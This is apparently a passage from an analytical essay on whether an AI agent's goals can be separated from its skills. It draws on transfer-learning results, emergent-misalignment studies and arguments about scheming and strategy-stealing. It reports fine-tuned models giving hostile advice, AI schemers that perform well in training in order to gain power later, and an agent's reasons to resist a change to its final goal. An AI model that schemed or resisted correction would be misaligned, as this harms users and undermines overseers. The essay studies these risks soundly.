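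Expert skill is harder to redirect. The National Academies Press chapter *How Experts Differ from Novices* attributes expertise to extensive knowledge of a field, not just to general abilities and strategies. This knowledge affects what experts notice and how they interpret it. They build it while doing particular tasks for particular purposes, and the studies of bridge players, accountants and chess players suggest that some of it misleads them when the task changes.

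Both observations can be true because accepting a goal is different from pursuing it well. If someone asked a chess master to lose as quickly as possible against an opponent who was also trying to lose, the master would understand the request immediately. They would know how the pieces move and could think several moves ahead, so they would probably beat a beginner. But their sense of which positions are good would help them little, and they would probably play this game much worse than ordinary chess until they practised it. C1 would be true of the master, though they would have much less to learn than a beginner.

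A habit can persist even after a person has fully accepted a new goal, as when a smoker wants to quit. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes research on two kinds of plan for overcoming such habits. One names the outcome to avoid, such as "I will not press for outcome X", and the other links a cue to a new response, such as "if I see stimulus X, I will press Y". The cue-based plans reduced slips more in a laboratory task, perhaps because they give people a replacement response, which saves them from working out what the new goal requires each time. These plans also disrupted a response that volunteers had practised for five days, but they did not break unwanted smoking habits.

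## The cost of retraining a system for a new objective

C1 is the claim that a new goal makes an agent less competent until it learns more. This would be true whether the agent needed an afternoon's practice or had to repeat its entire training, so it helps to measure how much retraining the agent needs.

### The retargeting ratio

Let C_old(L, g) be the data or compute an existing agent needs to reach skill level L at a new goal g. Let C_fresh(L, g) be what an untrained agent of the same design needs to reach the same level. The *retargeting ratio* is

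ρ(L, g) = C_old(L, g) / C_fresh(L, g)

The ratio ρ excludes the cost of the existing agent's original training, because its owners have already paid for it. If ρ is near 0, almost all of the agent's competence carries over to the new goal. If it is near 1, the earlier training doesn't help with that goal, and training a new agent would cost about the same. If it is above 1, the earlier training makes the new goal harder to learn. The ratio is infinite for an agent that never reaches level L.

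Suppose a robot has learned to deliver to the laboratory in a large hospital, and its owners retrain it to deliver to the pharmacy. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Share of deliveries completed on time (L) | Practice trips, fresh robot | Practice trips, existing robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 800 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 50,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 |

The fresh robot soon wanders into the pharmacy by chance, while the existing robot first has to stop heading for the laboratory. After that, the existing robot learns much faster because it can already steer and open doors. But it also has a habit of waiting for the lift nearest the laboratory, which makes it slightly late, and this habit takes a long time to disappear. Any of the three ratios could be quoted for this robot, so a ratio means little unless its L is stated. The most relevant L for C1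 is probably the level a fresh agent reaches after full training, since the question is whether the existing agent can become as good as one trained for the new goal.

The ratio also depends on the new goal. It would be close to 0 for delivering to the room next to the laboratory, and higher for keeping the corridors clear, which uses little beyond the robot's steering. For a goal as easy as standing still, both costs are tiny, so we can learn almost nothing from their ratio. The choice of unit can also affect the ratio, since a planner with a complete map needs computation but no new data.

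### Transfer from English to Python

The best-known measurements of this kind come from language models. Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a large amount of general text, then often *fine-tune* it on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared models trained from scratch on Python code with models pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python. They varied model size and the amount of Python training data, and measured how well each model predicted Python it hadn't seen.

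For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a fresh model of the same size would need to do equally well. The extra Python that the fresh model needs is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. The fresh model needs D_F + D_T characters to match a model fine-tuned on D_F, so the retargeting ratio in data is

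ρ = D_F / (D_F + D_T)

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 142 million characters. The ratio is then about 0.002, which means the pretrained model needs about a fifth of one percent of the Python that a fresh one does. (In the measured curves for this case, Hernandez and colleagues found that D_T was about 1,000 times D_F, whereas the fitted formula gives about 475 times.)

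The formula also shows how the ratio changes with the circumstances:

| Pretraining | Parameters | Python for fine-tuning, characters | Retargeting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 40 million | 300,000 | 0.21% |
| English text | 40 million | 3 million | 1.4% |
| English text | 400 million | 300,000 | 0.09% |
| Half text, half other programming languages | 40 million | 300,000 | 0.05% |

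More fine-tuning data makes the model better at Python, so the second row is for a higher L than the first. Pretraining saves a smaller share of the data at the higher L, but it saves more if the model is larger or has already learned other programming languages.

Pretraining could be harmful at the highest levels of skill. Small pretrained models never caught up with fresh ones, even with 10 or 100 times the data at which a model of that size nearly stops improving, so no one measured a finite ratio for them at that level. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect *ossification*. They think better tuning might have prevented it, and that large models might behave differently.

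Fine-tuning's advantage over training from scratch also looks smaller in compute than in data. With 10 billion characters of Python, fine-tuned models needed about as much compute as models trained from scratch in the most efficient way, even without counting the compute used for pretraining.

These results probably make retargeting look easier than it often is. The models were trained throughout on the same formal objective, predicting the next piece of text, and a model can usually learn Python without giving up what it knows about English. But when a robot has to turn left where it always turned right, its old habit conflicts directly with its new goal. Hernandez and colleagues tested no reinforcement learning and fine-tuned only on Python, so they didn't measure such conflicts.

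Later researchers have tried other formulas. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits results from a model with 2.8 billion parameters to

loss = (A·p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is a minimum that no amount of data removes. Unlimited pretraining would reduce the first term in the brackets to zero but leave G, the *transfer gap*, which only fine-tuning could make up for. G would probably be large for a goal that has little in common with anything in the pretraining data. The paper warns that another formula might well predict the results better.

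For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that performance on new tasks depended most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and only modestly on the amount of fine-tuning data. This fits a low retargeting ratio, because most of the skill at the new task came from pretraining.

### When earlier training slows later learning

A network trained on many tasks in succession can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of new photographs correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a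 simple linear model, or worse.

A second experiment compared a retrained network with a fresh one, as the retargeting ratio requires. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, and also trained a new network from scratch at each stage. The retrained network did better at first, so its earlier training was useful. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. The experiment measured accuracy after training, not how much training each network needed to reach a set accuracy, so one can't calculate ρ. But the retrained network failed to reach the fresh one's final accuracy.

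Neural networks can also lose their ability to learn during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant for long enough, so the collapse did not require a changing task. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and a related algorithm, Rainbow, could also lose their ability to learn in continual learning problems.

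The networks that lost plasticity had difficulty learning because most of their units had become inactive and their weights had often grown large. This cause differs from the one in the argument from stored solutions, where a robot with the wrong habit may still be able to learn a new one.

Penalising large weights helped preserve plasticity in many cases. The most effective method, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. Loss of plasticity is a reason to expect some old agents to have ratios above 1, but engineers who plan for retraining can probably avoid much of it. A single change of goal is also far less demanding than 2,000 tasks in a row, though *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, cites cases where a single round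 of pretraining led to worse performance.

### Redirecting a language model

A language model can switch from summarising a contract to translating it after a one-sentence prompt. A new network would need full pretraining before it could do either, so the retargeting ratio for such tasks is practically zero. Hernandez and colleagues estimated, by a long extrapolation, that a model the size of GPT-3 with no fine-tuning on Python would predict Python code as well as a new model trained on 370 million characters of it. By the same estimate, 300 characters of examples would be equivalent to 2.8 times as much data.

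Fine-tuning takes more computation than prompting, but not much compared with pretraining. Many of the experiments below use 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the dataset would have 3 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, one pass through this dataset would take less than a millionth of the pretraining computation. A developer's full post-training, which often includes long reinforcement learning, takes far more.

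These changes are all easy to make, but they don't all change the same thing. When a user assigns a model a different task, its standing dispositions, such as its honesty or its willingness to help with a crime, stay the same. Fine-tuning can change those dispositions, but the model might still be bad at achieving what it is now disposed to do, which is what C1 concerns.

### Emergent misalignment

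Some surprising evidence about dispositions comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention.

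The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the choice of questions matters a lot, since the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

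Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others:

- a model fine-tuned on secure code
- a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests
- a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class about security

None of these became misaligned in a similar way. The last comparison suggests that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. The model trained on unrequested insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so its dispositions did not all change together.

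The effect doesn't depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, they take the reinforcement learning result as a sign that the training activates something the model has already learned.

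### A few internal directions

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and tested the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The most powerful was active in text by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were associated with sarcasm.

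Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering single features could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

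Nadaf looked for such directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's activity between the two runs was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing these directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

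However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf tested only one model. In his runs, fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material, contrary to what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

Steering doesn't always undo all the effects of fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose misalignment rate rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty, using a direction found in the original model, made it score higher on an honesty test than the original. But 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned, so the honesty direction accounts for only part of what the fine-tuning changed.

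### Entangled, but cheap to move together

Emergent misalignment may be evidence that a model's dispositions are entangled. Developers who train a model to write insecure code for security testing might also change how it answers people in distress. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the narrow lesson from the broad one by changing the training schedule, but found no strong cases in which a model fitted the training data about as well and stayed better aligned. This supports P4 because it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't keep each disposition in a separate part of the model.

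The same results show that a little training can change a whole group of dispositions. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original rates even after longer training.

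*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on how quick and lasting such repairs are. The researchers alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and data, so this doesn't overturn their result, but someone should check whether answer length affected it too.

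The two readings are compatible, because a model may be easy to push from one familiar character to another but hard to change in a single respect. Pretraining data contains many villains, so the model has already learned how they talk. Turning it into one is easy in the same way that sending a goal-conditioned robot to another room on its list is easy. This is weaker evidence about how easily a model could be retrained to pursue a goal that no character in the training data pursues.

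Emergent misalignment is also weak evidence about competence. Betley and colleagues describe the misaligned behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. They mainly test whether an answer is harmful and coherent, and a model can recommend enslaving humanity without being good at planning it. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that some standing dispositions can be changed with little training, but it leaves C1 largely untested.

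A single misalignment rate can hide which dispositions changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning and measured loss of capability separately. Models with similar overall rates often differed considerably in which behaviours had increased. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no increase. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

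### What a proper measurement would need

A good measurement of the retargeting ratio would have to do several things that these experiments do only in part:

- change the objective while keeping the environment and the available actions the same
- give the old and fresh agents the same design and equally careful tuning
- include some goals that conflict with the old one, as well as goals that are merely different
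- record the cost at every level of skill, up to the best that a fresh agent achieves
- report data and compute separately
- test how well the agent achieves the new goal, and not only whether it tries to

For a language model, the ratio also depends on what counts as a fresh agent. An untrained network would have to learn language from nothing, so almost any pretrained model would have a ratio near zero. That would show the value of pretraining, but not whether practice at one goal makes another harder to learn. A better experiment would start with two copies of the same pretrained model. Researchers would train the first copy for a long time on the old objective and then on the new one, and train the second only on the new one. To isolate the effect of the old goal, they would divide the amount of training the first copy needed on the new objective by the amount the second needed. This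 would also avoid repeating pretraining.

Wang and colleagues compared models that had and hadn't been through safety training. After fine-tuning on written examples of bad advice, the two versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. When reinforcement learning was used to reward bad advice instead, a reasoning model without safety training became substantially more misaligned than one with it. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model that rarely gives bad advice would have few chances to be rewarded for it.

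This comparison covers only how far dispositions moved, not how much training each model would need to become equally skilled at a new aim. The most useful next step would be to measure an agent that has had long reinforcement learning on a single objective, such as winning at chess or completing software projects, and is then retrained to pursue a conflicting one. If the argument from stored solutions is right, the ratios should be highest for agents like these, but none of the experiments here tested one.

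## Whether inseparable goals weaken the orthogonality thesis

Suppose researchers measured such an agent and found that, after long practice at one objective, it needed almost as much training as a fresh network to become good at a conflicting one. C1 would then be true in a strong form. Whether C2 would follow, the conclusion that intelligence and goals are not freely combinable, depends on what a critic means by "freely combinable". It could be any of these claims:

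- *Possibility*: for any goal, there could be a highly capable agent that pursues it.
- *Equal difficulty*: a goal makes a capable agent no harder to build, apart from the difficulty of working out how to achieve that goal.
- *Exchange*: one could give any existing capable agent any other goal, and it would pursue the new goal about as capably.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, possibility, from a strong form, equal difficulty. C1 directly contradicts only exchange. If the laboratory robot becomes clumsy when an engineer sends it to the pharmacy, exchange is false. But an excellent pharmacy robot could still exist, and it might have been no harder to train than the laboratory robot.

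Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes makes it easy to assume that an agent's goals could be replaced without changing its intelligence. Armstrong is more careful in *General purpose intelligence*, where he says he won't try to show that the two can vary freely "in any dynamical sense" and defends only the claim that agents with any combination of them can exist.

### Training for the odd goal from the start

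A commenter on Millidge's post *Orthogonality is expensive* replied that the thesis doesn't require agents with different goals to be related to each other, only that they all be possible. He agreed with much of the post, and expected that two agents with the same amount of computation might learn more about metallurgy or more about prime numbers, depending on their goals. This is close to P3, but both agents are still possible, because each knows what it needs to know.

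Armstrong supports possibility with a thought experiment. Imagine an agent with unlimited computing power that has some strange goal G, and suppose it tries to design and train a machine that could exist in the real world and pursue G. If it can succeed, a capable agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer isn't. Someone who denies this has to believe several other things about G:

- no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue it
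- no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent
- a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build one would fail
- a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so itself

The premises about stored solutions don't support any of these beliefs, and AlphaZero's training method produced strong players even for a variant of chess with a different way to win. The argument relies on being able to train an agent for G. Armstrong assumes that the goal is measurable, so one can pair it with a reward signal. If nobody can measure progress towards a goal, training may well produce an agent with some other goal, but that wouldn't show that the intended agent is impossible.

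Armstrong also distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligent systems that people might build. *Incompleteness* means that none of these systems could have certain large categories of goals. *Convergence* means that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely but finds incompleteness somewhat more plausible. Inseparable goals could add a little to the case for incompleteness. For example, if the only practical way to build a very capable system were to train it on human writing, developers might find it hard to give it goals unrelated to anything people write about.

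### Repurposing an agent that already exists

Some of Armstrong's other arguments would support exchange if they worked well enough. In one, he observes that a gunman can make a person do almost anything without changing their intelligence. The person's final goal is to survive, and their instrumental goal becomes whatever the gunman wants. A designer could put both roles in one AI, with a simple component that measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system when there is none. Changing what this component measures would then redirect the system.

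This changes what the system tries to do, but C1 concerns how well it does it. A chess master forced at gunpoint to lose quickly would try very hard to do so, but would still have a sense of which positions are good that was developed for winning.

Another argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Armstrong suggests connecting one to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about its options and choose the one that best achieves G. He finds it hard to believe that agents could predict well but lose this ability when their goals changed. However, this does happen to some extent in specialized agents. MuZero's predictions were worst for the actions it was least likely to choose, and a new goal usually requires some of those actions.

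An oracle that can answer any question is already separate from any particular goal, so it doesn't establish that ordinary agents' goals are separable. It is better evidence that somebody could build an agent with separable goals. Even then, the human-level AI would have to think of the actions to ask the oracle about, and Shah's objection to redirecting a search was that most of the selection happens at that stage.

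Armstrong accepts a version of C1 in a third case. He proposes creating new goals by flipping a few bits in an AI or adding bugs to it. This would probably make the AI less intelligent, so he suggests using evolution or other improvements to restore its intelligence. Doing so would probably also undo some of the change in its goals.

### Whether every goal has equally good heuristics

The claim of equal difficulty is harder to assess than the claim of possibility. It might seem to fail if some goals have no good heuristics. Xu raised this problem with the example of the chess engine that tries to keep its pawns. There may be no quick way to judge positions for keeping pawns that works as well as the existing ways to judge them for winning.

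But this wouldn't refute equal difficulty. The strong form makes an exception for how hard the goal is to achieve, and a shortage of heuristics is part of that difficulty. Yudkowsky's test compares an agent that wants paperclips with people who are paid to make them. If there were no good heuristics for making paperclips, both would do badly. A counterexample has to be a goal that handicaps the agent in some further way, such as making it worse at learning or acquiring resources.

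The *strategy-stealing assumption* is roughly the claim that the competition for influence has no large handicaps of this kind. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra token never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a token anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

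Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to the long-run future. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence that they can decide how to use later. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups that compete as well as the AI does, nothing favours any of the 100 contestants, so each can expect an equal share of the influence. Humans would keep 99% of the total. (Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.)

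The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. A method of making money works the same way whatever the money is for, so a paperclip agent and a hospital agent could store many of the same solutions and differ only in how they spent the money.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. In the one he considers most important, people learn to build smart AIs but can't choose their goals. If smart AIs inevitably wanted paperclips, then building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips too. In other cases, the content of an agent's values affects how well it competes:

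- People may find it easier to build effective institutions around some values than others, and society could end up pursuing generalised versions of short-term metrics.
- An AI that serves living humans has to protect them, so a rival that doesn't need them can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague.
- Simple ideologies may be easier to persuade people of than subtle values.
- Agents whose values are easy to state formally may find it easier to strike bargains with each other.

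These are reasons to doubt the strictest form of equal difficulty, but they give little support to the hope that good goals have a built-in advantage, because in each of them complicated human values are at a disadvantage.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. How much a failure matters depends on how long agents compete and how large the handicap is. Suppose paperclip agents start with 1% of all resources and grow them by 10% a year, while hospital agents start with the other 99% and grow them by 9%. The paperclip agents catch up after about 500 years, or after about 99 years if the hospital agents' growth is only 5%. Christiano also points out that a majority doesn't have to outgrow a minority that it can simply stop.

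### The price of keeping goals separate

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge describes a trade-off curve with full separation at one end. An agent there has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and do without stored solutions and other shortcuts that would make it less general. Few agents have the resources for this, which he thinks is why humans and powerful trained networks show only partial separation. The future might contain a few fully general systems if generality takes few resources, or a huge number of small specialised ones if it takes a great many.

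Millidge presents the trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The best reply is that this average includes worlds with no regularities. The goals people are likely to give an AI involve the same physics, people and economy, so an agent can reuse much of what it has learned. For such goals, generality sometimes improves performance. KataGo was quicker to learn how to win when it also predicted the margin of victory, and the household agent in Guo and colleagues' experiments succeeded more often after practising alternative goals.

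The curve may therefore be fairly flat across familiar goals and steep beyond them, though nobody has measured it. Millidge makes a good argument against exchange, but it would count against equal difficulty only if the curve were worse for some goals than for others, because an agent that specialises in paperclips from the start loses nothing by being inflexible.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

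Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Some parts of an agent mix beliefs and values, and greater intelligence changes these parts without determining what they become.

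One of her arguments concerns bounded rationality, or reasoning with limited computation. An ideally rational agent has consistent preferences that a utility function can represent, but computing what it would do is intractable in complex environments. Unintelligent agents therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences, while intelligent ones face pressure to make theirs consistent because others can exploit inconsistency. Suppose a robot prefers the laboratory to the pharmacy, the pharmacy to the ward, and the ward to the laboratory. Someone could charge it a small fee for each move to a place it prefers until it ran out of money. If intelligence tends to remove preferences like these, then an agent's intelligence isn't independent of what it values.

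This seems right, but it restricts the form of a goal much more than its content. An agent can consistently want as many paperclips as possible, or as many staples. Taylor herself cites the freedom to choose any utility function as her main reason for doubting that goals converge.

Her other argument is that values can reuse mental machinery. If equal difficulty were exactly right, the shortest program for an agent should have a length of about

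length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

If an agent thinks by finding abstract mathematical structures in the world, a goal that it can express in terms of those structures adds very little to its program, which already contains the machinery for finding them. Some pairings of goal and intelligence are then simpler and more natural than others.

The reply is that reuse can only shorten the program. Adding a goal never lengthens the program by much more than the goal's own description, and some goals add less. A highly capable agent would probably also have concepts for most things that people can name, because it has to predict them. It could then reuse its concept of a paperclip as easily as its concept of a hospital. The rest of the argument is mainly about likelihood. If training tends to find simple programs, it may produce the natural pairings more often, which matters for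 forecasting AI systems but doesn't make other pairings impossible.

Taylor also points out that intelligent agents revise their basic picture of what exists, and that a goal may not survive the revision intact. For example, a paperclip is a clear idea to someone who thinks in terms of objects, but less clear to someone who thinks in terms of quantum fields. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that builds on Taylor's thesis, argues that a paperclip agent must keep working to translate its goal into its latest physics and to resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and so might lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake.

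A paperclip agent can seek intelligence as a means to paperclips, but the essay argues that this doesn't settle which motives would survive long competition. That is fair, but the essay doesn't estimate how much effort translating the goal would take. It could be very little for an agent that can do advanced physics, just as people still know what water is after learning chemistry. The essay also acknowledges that a system with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent others from competing. One commenter adds that ants are very successful without much intelligence, so competition needn't favour the smartest agents.

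The looser versions of the thesis allow a small loss of efficiency. Under the standard Yudkowsky proposed to Christiano, the thesis would still be true if the paperclip agent were 5% less efficient than its rivals. The claim of equal difficulty is probably false if it means exactly equal, but neither Taylor's arguments nor the premises about stored solutions show that the differences are large.

### Clean and messy goals

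Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes what inseparability might look like inside an AI. A *clean* agent, like the factored delivery robot, has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a *messy* agent, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations set off. It is hard to say which parts of such an agent are final goals and which are subgoals, skills or beliefs.

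Carlsmith regards this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason about how to do a task they have never done before, and often do it decently on the first attempt. They also take a biscuit from the jar without having decided to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts would fail in another market. Because an AI with limited resources also has to choose between instinct and reasoning, Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain messy to some degree.

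Values and skills can also be mixed. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob would probably be worse at the job, because his compassion would slow and distract him. However, some spies work well for governments they despise, so the size of this effect must vary a lot.

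The example comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether an AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. To turn an honest but messy model into a schemer, training might have to change its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention as well as its goals, and a small adjustment would bring no immediate benefit. People often imagine a simpler change, in which training slightly adjusts the contents of the model's goal slot. A schemer might also perform worse, as Bob does, than a model interested in the task for its own sake.

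### An agent that retrains itself

A very capable agent might overcome C1 by learning new heuristics, as people do when they change careers. People offered a fortune for paperclips would, as Yudkowsky describes, ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for better plans. They would get better at this with practice. A more intelligent agent should learn faster, so adopting a new goal should become easier as capability rises.

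This is plausible for the time that retraining takes. An agent that learns 100 times as fast can replace a million hours of practice in 10,000. But if a fresh agent of the same design would also learn 100 times as fast, retraining takes just as long relative to starting again. That relative time falls only if the existing agent learns faster because of things it has already learned, such as how to plan an experiment or check its own work. This is likely for systems like language models, which acquire most of their general abilities in training.

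The agent also needs a way to tell whether practice is making it better at the new goal. In AlphaZero's training, the rules of the game determine the score of each finished game, which provides this feedback. If an engineer changed the scoring and restarted the training, the program would learn new heuristics for the new objective.

Self-retraining demands much less of an agent's structure, because the engineer has to find and replace only the part that judges the results of practice, rather than everything the goal has shaped. But P4 applies to that part too. If the agent judges its practice with a sense of progress learned under the old goal, it will practise the wrong things. For example, a delivery robot told to keep the corridors clear might count a practice run as successful because the parcels arrived.

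A person who changes careers usually avoids this problem because some deeper aim, such as earning a living, stays the same, and they drop the new career if it stops serving that aim. When an agent's *final* goal changes, no deeper aim stays the same. The agent also has reasons to resist the change, since doing well at the new goal would usually come at the expense of the old one. A capable agent can therefore readily retrain itself for a new subgoal, but to do so for a new final goal, it first needs an outside evaluator or a change to its own standard of success.

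Some skills would need little retraining because they are useful for nearly every goal. Armstrong mentions gaining power, becoming more intelligent, and cooperating with other agents, which involves negotiating, threatening and cajoling. General knowledge of language, science and people would also carry over. An agent would mainly lose its feel for the particular situations and outcomes that its old goal made important. The skills that carry over best include those that would make an agent with bad goals dangerous.

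### Consequences for correcting and corrupting goals

If goals are hard to separate from skills, developers will probably find it harder to correct an AI's goal late in training. A small edit might leave habits that still serve the old goal, or produce an agent that pursues the new one badly. This is a reason to check early in training what an agent is learning to pursue. The kind of practice also matters. One commenter on Millidge's post suggests that a chat system is easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with power-seeking, while the reverse is true of a system trained to win games. If so, alignment could become harder as developers train AIs to carry out long-term plans.

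The same entanglement gives some protection against corruption. A thief who wanted a stolen model to run an unfamiliar kind of criminal operation might have to train it at length before it could do this well. Accidental changes in training would also be less likely to produce a competent agent with a completely new goal. The protection is weaker against goals close to something the model already knows. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o behave like a villain. Carlsmith, who takes messy goals seriously, still put the probability of scheming at 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

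None of this is a reason to expect the goals to be benign, because stored solutions tie an agent to whatever goal it practised, good or bad. Suppose designers wanted a robot to find the laboratory, but it learned to head for the right-hand end of the corridor. With practice it would get better at reaching the wrong place, and the later the designers noticed the mistake, the more they would have to undo.
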